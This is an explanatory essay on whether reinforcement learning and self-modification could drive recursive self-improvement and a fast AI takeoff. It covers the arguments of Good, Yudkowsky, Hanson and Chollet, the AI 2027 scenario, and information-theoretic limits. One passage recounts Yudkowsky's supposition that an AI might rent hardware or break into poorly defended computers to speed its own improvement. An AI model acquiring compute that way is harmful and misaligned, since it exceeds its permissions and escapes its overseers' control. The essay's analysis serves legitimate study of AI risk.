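# Would reinforcement learning and self-modification speed up recursive self-improvement in AI systems?

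## What are recursive self-improvement, reinforcement learning and self-modification?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at improving itself further. In the 1960s, long before any system could attempt this, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Two methods may be able to drive such a process. In reinforcement learning, or reward training, a system acts, receives a score, and is changed to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-modification, a system makes lasting changes to its own program, internal numbers or way of learning. People disagree about how quickly either method could improve AI systems, partly because they use the same phrase to mean different things.

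### Three kinds of improvement

A chess program that its engineers tune every month gets better but contributes nothing to the tuning. If it instead plays against itself overnight and keeps what it learns, it improves itself, but it uses the same learning procedure every night, one the engineers wrote. Its improvement would be recursive only if it used its growing ability to write a better learning procedure for the next night. Chess programs don't do this, because skill at chess doesn't help with writing learning procedures. A language model's skill at writing software could help, since learning procedures are software.

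Only recursive self-improvement can accelerate by itself. Under a fixed procedure, one gain does nothing to make the next one cheaper. Suppose instead that the first gain takes 100 days and that every gain cuts the work on the next by a fifth. The second then takes 80 days, the third 64, and ten gains take about 446 days where a fixed procedure would need 1,000. That sum assumes that all the gains are equally hard to find. If each is 30 per cent harder than the one before, the second takes 104 days and the third about 108, so the process slows down even though it is recursive. (The returns parameter, r, puts a number on this race: it is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.)

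*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), gives an example of self-improvement that soon stops. A program that optimises other programs for speed can also run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more it finds nothing left to improve. Yampolskiy doesn't count adding resources as recursion either. A system that buys more memory performs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might be.

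In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind gives a test for recursive self-improvement that could in principle be applied. Each successor must make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue along a whole sequence of systems. A steepening progress curve is weak evidence of recursion because, as Sunehag warns, progress can speed up in calendar time when more people and machines are working on it, even if each improvement takes more total work.

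*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. In plain self-improvement the improver stays fixed while the rest of the system changes, whereas in recursive self-improvement the improver changes too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates the improver from the learner by how the system uses a component, so the same component can serve as both. For example, a neural network is part of the learner while it solves a maths problem and part of the improver while it writes code for the next training run. Liu and colleagues caution against assuming that a generally better model is also a better improver. A system can keep producing better agents with the same update strategy, and those gains alone don't show that its ability to produce further gains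 has grown.

Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Some leading developers apply it to any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others require AI to improve models fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet".

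Autonomy and recursion are separate properties. A system that designed its successors unaided would meet Anthropic's definition, but it would fail Sunehag's if each successor took more resources than the last. A laboratory where people and models work together could meet Sunehag's definition but not Anthropic's. Recursive self-improvement also doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

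### How a language model learns

Most of the current debate is about large language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues. At each step, the model computes scores for the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A selection rule picks one, the token is added to the text, and the step repeats. The scores depend on the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to change its behaviour.

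A language model is first trained on text. A training program runs the model over books, web pages and source code, and adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of what people have written, but it has been trained only to continue text plausibly, so it may complete a sum with a plausible but wrong answer.

Reward training needs tasks and a checker that determines whether an attempt succeeded. The checker can be a proof checker, a set of unit tests, the rules of a game or another model. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score.

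Suppose the task is 17 × 24. The model samples eight answers, which differ because sampling is partly random. One answer works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds them to get 408. Another miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and gets 398. The working doesn't affect the score. In the set-up that *ExGRPO* (2025) describes, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Say it gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight answers pass.

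A popular method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with the rest of its group. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's "advantage", which is how much better or worse it did than the group:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the answer's score, μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. With two passes out of eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in right answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update. Over many problems, the model increasingly uses approaches that tend to produce correct answers.

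This signal is crude because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. An attempt that reached 408 from the wrong intermediate numbers, 350 + 58, would score as high as one with sound working. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *DSDR* (2026) notes this dependence on variation within the group. In this simple form, reward training can work on a problem only once the model sometimes solves it.

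Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that crude scores based only on outcomes lead a language model to write long chains of reasoning. Its R1-Zero model was trained on rewards directly from a base model, without first imitating human-written reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, explains that the scores came from simple rules that checked whether the answer and its format were correct.

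### What a system can change in itself

In the reward training just described, a program that people wrote changes the model. With self-modification, the system itself controls some of the changes, which it can make in three places.

The scaffold is the most accessible part of an agent to modify. It is the ordinary program around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. It builds the prompt, calls the model, may run tests on the answer, and decides whether to try again. Both people and the agent can read and edit it, which is why Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard scaffold changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. An edit takes effect at the next run and lasts until a person or program edits the file again. Developers can also keep the edited scaffold when they switch to a new model, although instructions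 that compensate for one model's weaknesses may do little for another.

A change to the weights takes effect whenever the model runs, without the model having to look up a file, but it applies only to that model. If developers train a successor from scratch, whatever the old weights encoded has to be passed on in another form, such as training data.

The learning procedure is the code and settings that determine which tasks to use in training, how to turn scores into weight changes, and which changes to keep. Altering it doesn't affect the model already running, but it does affect the next training run and every later model that developers train the same way. The benefits arrive slowly, but the alteration directly improves the part of the system that makes improvements.

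Much of what people call self-improvement leaves a system's scaffold, weights and learning procedure unchanged. A model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has improved the draft, but the model itself is the same when the episode ends. Chen and colleagues order the methods that act during a model's deployment by how long their effects last. Revised outputs last only for the episode, weight updates for a particular query last a session, and scaffold changes can accumulate indefinitely. A lasting change need not be an improvement. Yampolskiy reserves "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement, such as a computer virus rewriting its code to avoid detection. The wider sense, any persistent change that a system makes to its own scaffold, weights or learning procedure, is more useful here because it leaves open whether the change helps.

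### How much of reward training is self-improvement?

Reward training can arguably be called self-improvement, because the model learns from its own attempts. In the arithmetic example, however, the model supplied only the eight attempts. A person chose the problem, supplied the answer 408, and wrote both the checker and the rule that turns scores into weight changes. The training makes the model better at sums but not at deciding which sums to practise.

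Leading laboratories need so much of this human work that an industry supplies it. Sunehag cites the data company Scale AI, which reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with a way to score them. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external checker "bounded self-refinement" and place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in that category.

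Reward training becomes a stronger form of self-improvement as the system takes over the jobs that humans do. Researchers have already begun to hand over the job of writing tasks. Liu and colleagues describe two examples. In Absolute Zero, a model generates reasoning problems and code execution verifies them, while R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that attempts them. The Challenger is arguably part of the improver, since it determines what the Solver learns from. Training it is a modest step towards recursion, though the rule for updating the weights remains the one the designers chose.

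The checker is harder to hand over to the system itself. Across the papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, systems with stronger checkers demonstrated stronger self-improvement. Formal verifiers were the strongest checkers, and models' assessments of their own work were the weakest. A system that checks its own answers is more independent but, on that evidence, improves less. A fully recursive system would have to choose useful tasks, build reliable checkers, and revise its own learning procedure so that the next round needs fewer resources. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

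### Fast takeoff and the three broad answers

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman capability within months or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, defined it more narrowly. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

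Bostrom also used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. The guide shows how weak the feedback can be before then. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The same 10 per cent gain in a tool that did nearly all the staff's work would make them close to 10 per cent more productive.

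People who think reinforcement learning and self-modification would lead to a fast takeoff argue that the process could accelerate without outside help, given enough computing power. They expect that once models can do all of AI research, each one will build a better successor. In the version Anthropic sketches, the pace then depends on the supply of computing power or on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

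Sceptics reply that in a closed loop, a model's attempts come from its own weights, so training on them can sharpen or reorder what the base model contained but can't add to it. This worry is older than language models. Yampolskiy described the field's fundamental open problem as whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent one that is more capable, and so more complex.

One can also accept that the gains are real but expect other inputs to limit them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human review, experimental capacity and secure execution among the bottlenecks that can get worse as the volume of work rises. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as its models have written more of its code. Someone who takes this view can expect years of rapid progress and still doubt that AI will go from human-level to far superhuman within months.

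## Why might these routes lead to a fast takeoff?

The case for a fast takeoff began as an argument about design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity*.

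The steps in Good's argument before the explosion follow almost from his definition, but the explosion doesn't. Suppose the first successor is 50 per cent better than the original, the second is 25 per cent better than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2.4 times the original's ability. An explosion requires the gains to stay large and come quickly, and Good's argument doesn't show that they would. It doesn't give a date either, though he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first machine in the twentieth century.

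Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates the idea as a chain of AIs, each of which creates a successor that is better at intellectual work, including AI research. Modern versions of the argument depend mostly on skill at AI research. A system wouldn't have to beat people at everything, as Good's machine did, to start improving its successors.

### When a mind redesigns itself

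Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tried to supply Good's missing step in a series of blog essays in 2008. The essays were one side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects as a book.

Yudkowsky argued that, historically, the things a design process produced had almost no effect on the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, but cats' brains did nothing to improve natural selection. People produced science, and each discovery made others easier, but the brains making the discoveries stayed the same. There were a few exceptions, such as sex and writing, and he thought everything went faster after each one. An AI that could rewrite its own cognitive algorithms would be an exception on a much larger scale.

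His example is a program for storing and retrieving memories. Writing a better one is an ordinary programming task for an AI. But if the AI's own memory runs on the old program, the AI can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $500 in interest over 50 years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner puts every payment into more bonds at the same rate, the holding grows to about $11,700. In the first case, the total interest y grows in proportion to time, y = mt. In the second, the holding y grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. Yudkowsky didn't think equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to explain why he wouldn't extend past trends into a future that contains a feedback loop the past lacked.

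The loop need not produce fast growth. Yudkowsky argued, using an analogy from nuclear physics, that it should either level off or grow explosively. Suppose one unit of improvement makes possible k further units, each of which makes possible k more. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), so k = 0.5 gives 2 units in all and k = 0.9 gives 10. If k stays above 1, the total has no limit. As examples of levelling off, he gave programs that optimise their own code and EURISKO, an early AI program that made a few useful revisions to its own rules of thumb and then stalled. He argued that steady progress at a pace people would find comfortable would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

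Yudkowsky's evidence that k is above 1 was mostly biological. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous step, and a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. So evolution, a blind search, did not meet steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Because human thinking has so many flaws, he saw no reason for such returns to begin right at the human level. Hanson replied that noticing a flaw is different from being able to fix it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

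The keyhole argument seems weaker to me­thodical readers than its vividness suggests.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) pointed out that m in the bond equation can take any value, so exponential growth could mean doubling only once a decade. Yudkowsky answered a similar doubt by saying that he was predicting very little, only that the speed would fall outside the narrow band that people regard as gradual. But people build the AI and do most of the early work on it, so the process starts inside that band. How soon it speeds up beyond the band depends on numbers that nobody had measured in 2008.

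Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, while a 2 GHz processor can take around 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week. A neuron would need more than 300,000 years to fire that many times. Hanson didn't dispute the calculation, but said it didn't show how easy good improvements would be to find. *Hard Takeoff* adds that an AI might suddenly gain far more hardware by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, each later improvement would apply to all the new machines. The amount of extra hardware an AI could gain this way looks smaller now that developers train models on the largest clusters they can afford.

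He expected the real acceleration to begin once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, though he said a takeoff lasting two years would still confirm his core argument.

### What reward training adds

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself by understanding its own design. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* doubted that this would work, because a real AI would probably consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, and rewriting the short program around them would gain little. Large language models largely fit this description. Reward training avoids the problem because a system can improve its weights without understanding them, using only attempts at a task and a way to check the results.

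The best-known modern statement of what this could achieve is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). It argues that imitating people can produce competence across many subjects but probably can't produce superhuman ability in the most important ones. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and no existing text contains proofs that nobody has found yet. A system that learns from its own experience doesn't have this limit. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for each human one, by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

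Human ratings can limit what a system learns, as human examples can. Silver and Sutton point out that if an expert rates each proposal, the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognise. They want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials. A person can still choose the goal, with a neural network combining the relevant measurements into a score.

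AI systems can also gather experience very quickly. If an attempt at a programming task takes ten minutes, a thousand machines can make 144,000 attempts a day. This requires a fast checker. A system that needs the result of a year-long drug trial must wait a year, however fast it runs, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may be a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. The brake is weaker for AI software because most of the work of improving it happens on computers, but a large training run can still take months.

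The third advantage comes closest to Good's chain. Silver and Sutton say that a strong system will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating training data, so the data has to improve as the system does. Reward training allows this, because practice on easier problems can make the model good enough to solve a hard one occasionally. The model can then learn from those successes, which may bring a still harder problem within reach. A new model can also train on the text of the successful attempts and start where the old one finished.

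None of this is strictly recursive yet. AlphaProof got much better at proving theorems, but not at designing systems like itself. Reinforcement learning can drive a takeoff only if it also makes AI systems better at AI research.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how a fast takeoff might happen. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-1 to help with its research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. The company never stops training the next model, Agent-2, and updates its weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. To build Agent-3, OpenBrain repeats a two-step cycle. It first uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies together. It then trains a new model to give answers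 of that quality directly, which is called distillation, and starts the next cycle from the new model.

In the AI 2027 scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 write code better than the best human programmers, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just part of research and experiments still need computing power. Agent-4, which is better than any person at research, raises the factor to about 50, or roughly a year of progress each week. Far superhuman systems follow by the end of 2027. The scenario therefore ends in a fast takeoff even with bottlenecks included, but this result depends on the multipliers, which are the forecasters' estimates.

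### Hanson: thousands of small insights

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that people had already tried something similar. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had the right idea long before almost anyone else and worked on it for years, but they never became radically productive, even at improving their own tools. They lost most of their funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

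He thought minds were like cities. New York works well because of countless details that depend on one another, and nobody has a deep theory for designing a vastly better city all at once. Even twenty insights into AI design, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered far too little for one project to overtake the world. He added that a system able to rewrite itself wouldn't necessarily do it wisely.

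Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. A word processor speeds up typing, but a writer's brain still has to come up with the ideas, and no software could rewrite the brain. If Engelbart expected a tool to make people 20 per cent more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain was 2 per cent. His team also depended on the outside world for most of its technology. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent gain in its own productivity increases that progress by only half a per cent. An AI able to do all the intellectual work itself would avoid both problems.

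This answer works for Engelbart, but it assumes the very kind of AI that the argument is meant to show we could get. It also doesn't address Hanson's wider point. He distinguished a system's "architecture", its few most basic features, from its "content", the many smaller parts that can be added or swapped. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Much of the debate was about whether a single system could do so, rather than about speed. Hanson himself thought that history gave some reason to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to world economic growth 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

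Language models so far provide a good deal of evidence for Hanson's emphasis on content. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers still buy large numbers of training tasks. People who now argue for a fast takeoff accept much of this, but add that a strong enough system can make the content itself. If so, the thousands of small insights could accumulate inside one company at machine speed, and Hanson's objection to a fast takeoff would lose most of its force.

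### Chollet: intelligence needs a world

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes a brain as one piece of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thought human intelligence is currently limited by the environment, not the brain, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He also argued that we can already observe recursive systems. Science builds tools and ideas that help with more science, yet Chollet thought its progress was roughly linear, and he expected intelligence to keep growing at a similar pace (Mind Matters, 2018).

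Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no mind can solve problems independently of its situation, and said that nobody serious had claimed otherwise. But he argued that some minds cope with far more situations than others. Humans, for example, evolved on Earth but can walk on the Moon, which an octopus can't.

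Chollet had backed his claim that there is no "general" intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is excellent for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it learns the bias of any coin. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads a chance of 5/6. A person is more general still and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of these methods beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence, most of which have no pattern. But the real world is full of patterns, which gives a more general learner a large advantage. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human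 games, as a system that did not need the culture that human players rely on.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about the theorem, but Chollet's argument from science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2008 essays that scientists improve their knowledge and instruments but not their brains, so the record of science can't show what happens when the researcher improves too. This means Chollet can't use that record to rule out acceleration, but it isn't evidence that acceleration would happen. The two men also describe the record differently. Yudkowsky had called the growth of human knowledge roughly exponential, then admitted in a postscript that he wasn't sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of earlier history. Whether science has sped up depends a great deal on what one counts as progress.

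A narrower version of Chollet's point about the environment is still true, since slow experiments and long training runs would hold back even a very capable AI.

### What the case depends on

Whether reward training and self-modification would produce a fast takeoff comes down to four factual premises.

1. New ability can come from inside the loop. A model's own attempts, together with the checker's verdicts, have to teach it things that neither its base model nor its human examples contained. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a successor trained on the results inherits the same ceiling.

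2. The new ability comes cheaply. AlphaProof needed few human proofs but a great many attempts. If every further step takes ten times as many attempts as the last, the supply of computing power will set the pace, even if no person has to do anything.

3. It spreads beyond tasks with a reliable checker. A proof checker can certify a proof, but no unit test can tell a researcher which experiment is worth a month of computing time. This premise could hold in part. A system that was superb only at mathematics and code would still speed up some AI research, and the people doing the rest would become the bottleneck.

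4. Returns don't fall too fast. Each improvement has to speed up the search for the next by more than the next is harder to find. Yudkowsky argued for this from the evolution of brains and Chollet against it from the history of science, and neither is a measurement of AI research.

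## Can a system learn anything new from its own output?

Sceptics reject the first premise, that a system can gain new ability from inside the loop. They think training a model on its own attempts can only rearrange what its weights already contain. Two theorems seem to support them. Both are sound, but neither measures skill, and the answer depends largely on whether the loop contains anything besides the model.

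### What processing can't add

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about chains. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is a record of it, and someone makes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the toss of a fair coin, it carries one bit. A witness who reports tosses correctly 90 per cent of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. If a second person passes the report on with the same reliability, the final listener hears the right result 82 per cent of the time and gets about 0.32 bits. However much time or computing power the second person uses to analyse the report, the listener can't get more than 0.53 bits.

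For a language model, Y is a model trained on text about the world, and Z is a successor trained only on what Y writes. If nothing in Y reflects what a particular patient weighed last Tuesday, neither Z nor any later successor will contain that information. A commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a forum discussion of these arguments, fully accepts this point. If you flip a coin and hide it, I don't know how it landed, and I can't find out by building a smarter successor. The commenter adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement aren't making the mistake of thinking otherwise.

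The inequality applies only when Z depends on X solely through Y. If a laboratory measures X again and uses the result to grade the successor's training data, information about X can reach Z without passing through Y, so the inequality no longer applies.

Mutual information also measures only reductions in uncertainty about X, so it is zero when X is fixed. For example, the product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so its mutual information with anything is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. By this measure, a model gains nothing when it goes from never getting this product right to always getting it right.

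### Mahoney's self-improving programs

The second theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single object rather than to an uncertain quantity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of pi have a low K because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

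In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist, sought a mathematical model of self-improvement without outside help. He excluded simulations in which an external test selects among random changes or agents receive information on how to improve. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by Yampolskiy, summarises the model Mahoney then wrote. Each program has a goal, a function that scores its output, and when given the special input −1, it outputs its successor. The first program counts as recursively self-improving if this produces an endless sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program eventually does better at the goal than the one before.

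The limit on complexity follows in a few steps. To describe the nth program, you don't have to write it out. You can give the first program and the number n, with an instruction to run P₁ on −1, run the result on −1, and carry on until the nth program appears. So:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

The term log₂ n is the length of n in binary, the next term allows more than enough bits to mark where the number ends, and c is the fixed length of the loop. For the millionth program, n takes 20 bits, and for the billionth it takes 30. Yampolskiy reports the bound as O(log n), leaving out the first program's length, and takes it to imply "a very limited amount of knowledge gain".

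That reading is hard to reconcile with the model, in which the same sequence improves forever. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers. A program multiplies its input by 1 and outputs a successor that multiplies by 2, which outputs one that multiplies by 3, and so on. This program meets the definition, and its successors keep improving while their complexity barely rises. The example is trivial, but it shows that the bound doesn't limit performance.

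Mahoney's model also covers very little of what people build. In an exchange with a correspondent called Denis (2008), he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution because he defined recursive self-improvement as using no external information that was unavailable at the start. He also conceded that nobody can draw a firm line between a program's code and its data. By his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is therefore no different from an ordinary program that does better when it runs longer.

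The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts that a closed system can't gain Kolmogorov complexity but denies that this stops it from improving. A program could set up an artificial biology, run a tournament among 10⁴⁴ organisms (roughly one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth), and print the winner. The winner would be no more complex than the program that specified the tournament. Randomly scrambling a few million of the winner's genes would make it enormously more complex and probably kill it. Random noise has the highest complexity, so a system doesn't obviously need more complexity to become more capable.

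A participant in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same point about prediction, using two programs that model a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements of the ball and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program can be shorter than the first and also predict the ball's path better.

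Yampolskiy also argues, without using Kolmogorov complexity, that no program can produce a more capable one. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, then the original could already solve that problem, with the rewriting as part of its solution. *Complexity and Intelligence* replies that by this reasoning "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". I think we can make the same objection by comparing how long each program takes.

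 The original may need a century to solve the problem by way of its successor, while the successor, once it exists, needs an afternoon.

The theory of computation limits what a closed system can learn. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and a closed system can't escape that limit by rewriting itself. But *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that observing the world wouldn't help much either, because a system can't recognise a true answer it finds there unless it can already check it. The limit is also extremely high. The essay describes a short program that simulates a universe in which a civilisation develops and does mathematics for trillions of years. Everything that civilisation proves counts as only a few hundred bits, because the program that generates it is that short.

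### When the gain is in the working-out

Noughts and crosses is a small example of the difference between information and usefulness. Its rules fit in a few lines, and they determine the result of perfect play from all 5,478 positions that can arise, and so the best moves in the 4,520 where the game isn't over. A short program can find those moves by playing every continuation to the end, which from an empty board means up to 255,168 complete games. A table of one best move for each unfinished position, at four bits a move, takes about 18,000 bits.

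In the classical sense, this table adds no information to the rules. Its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the short program that produced it, and someone with the rules and unlimited time wouldn't need it. But a player who knows only the rules can easily lose, and the table would let that player choose each move in a moment and never lose.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this observation into a definition. They ask how much structure an observer can extract from data with a limited amount of computing. Take all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes this total smallest:

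|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. For the program that minimizes the sum, Finzi and colleagues call the length the data's epiplexity and the remaining surprise its time-bounded entropy. The alternating string 010101… has low epiplexity because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses also have low epiplexity because no program predicts them better than guessing, and a program that guesses can be very short. Data has high epiplexity when it contains patterns that take a long program to capture, and capturing them reduces the surprise by more bits than it adds to the program's length.

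The epiplexity of the noughts and crosses table depends on how much time the observer has. An observer with time to search the whole game needs only the short search program, so the table has low epiplexity for that observer. One who must answer almost immediately needs a longer program with stored rules about blocking, forks and corners, so the table gives that observer a good deal of structure to learn.

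Finzi and colleagues use the definition to resolve three apparent paradoxes. One is that deterministic processing can't create information, yet people learn new mathematics by reasoning from axioms. Another is that the order of the data shouldn't matter, since the total information in two things is the same whichever comes first. In practice, it matters a lot. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from their product is hard. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written in two orders. Given enough compute, the models extracted more structure when the final board came before the moves, because they had to work out how the game could have reached it.

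The third paradox is the closest to the sceptics' slogan. A model that learns to predict data can at best match the process that generated it, so it seems the model could never contain more structure than that process. Finzi and colleagues offer a counterexample in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Shapes appear that travel and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power would predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less does better to learn the shapes and how they behave, which takes more information to describe than the rules.

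Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on even simpler systems called elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, from random starting states, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

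| Rule | What the model found | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repetitive behaviour that it learned quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent randomness on which it made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable behaviour that it kept learning | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and the programs did the same amount of work, but only rule 54 produced much for the model to learn. A system that trains on its own output can therefore use computation to create something learnable, but it can just as easily create noise. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, whether or not any later task needs it, and a model that has mastered rule 54 may be no better at anything else.

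Their theory is also weaker than their experiments. They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with growing epiplexity exist, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the length of the data. The larger amounts are estimates from training neural networks, and the quicker estimation method typically gives figures several times larger than the more rigorous one.

The essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion from practice in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. The inequality limits what an ideal reasoner could learn from a dataset, but no real model comes close to extracting everything its data imply, and how much it extracts also depends on how much computing it uses. Gwern's example is Stockfish, a chess program that searches many moves ahead. Developers can have Stockfish play a huge number of games and train a language model on the transcripts, and the model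 will then play fast chess quite well without searching. The rules of chess already imply everything in the transcripts, but the transcripts contain the results of Stockfish's search, so the model doesn't have to repeat it.

Distillation from a model's own best attempts works the same way without Stockfish. Gwern describes it as training the model to be as smart as a group of its own copies. The method depends on selecting good attempts, because a model that selects its mistakes will learn them just as efficiently.

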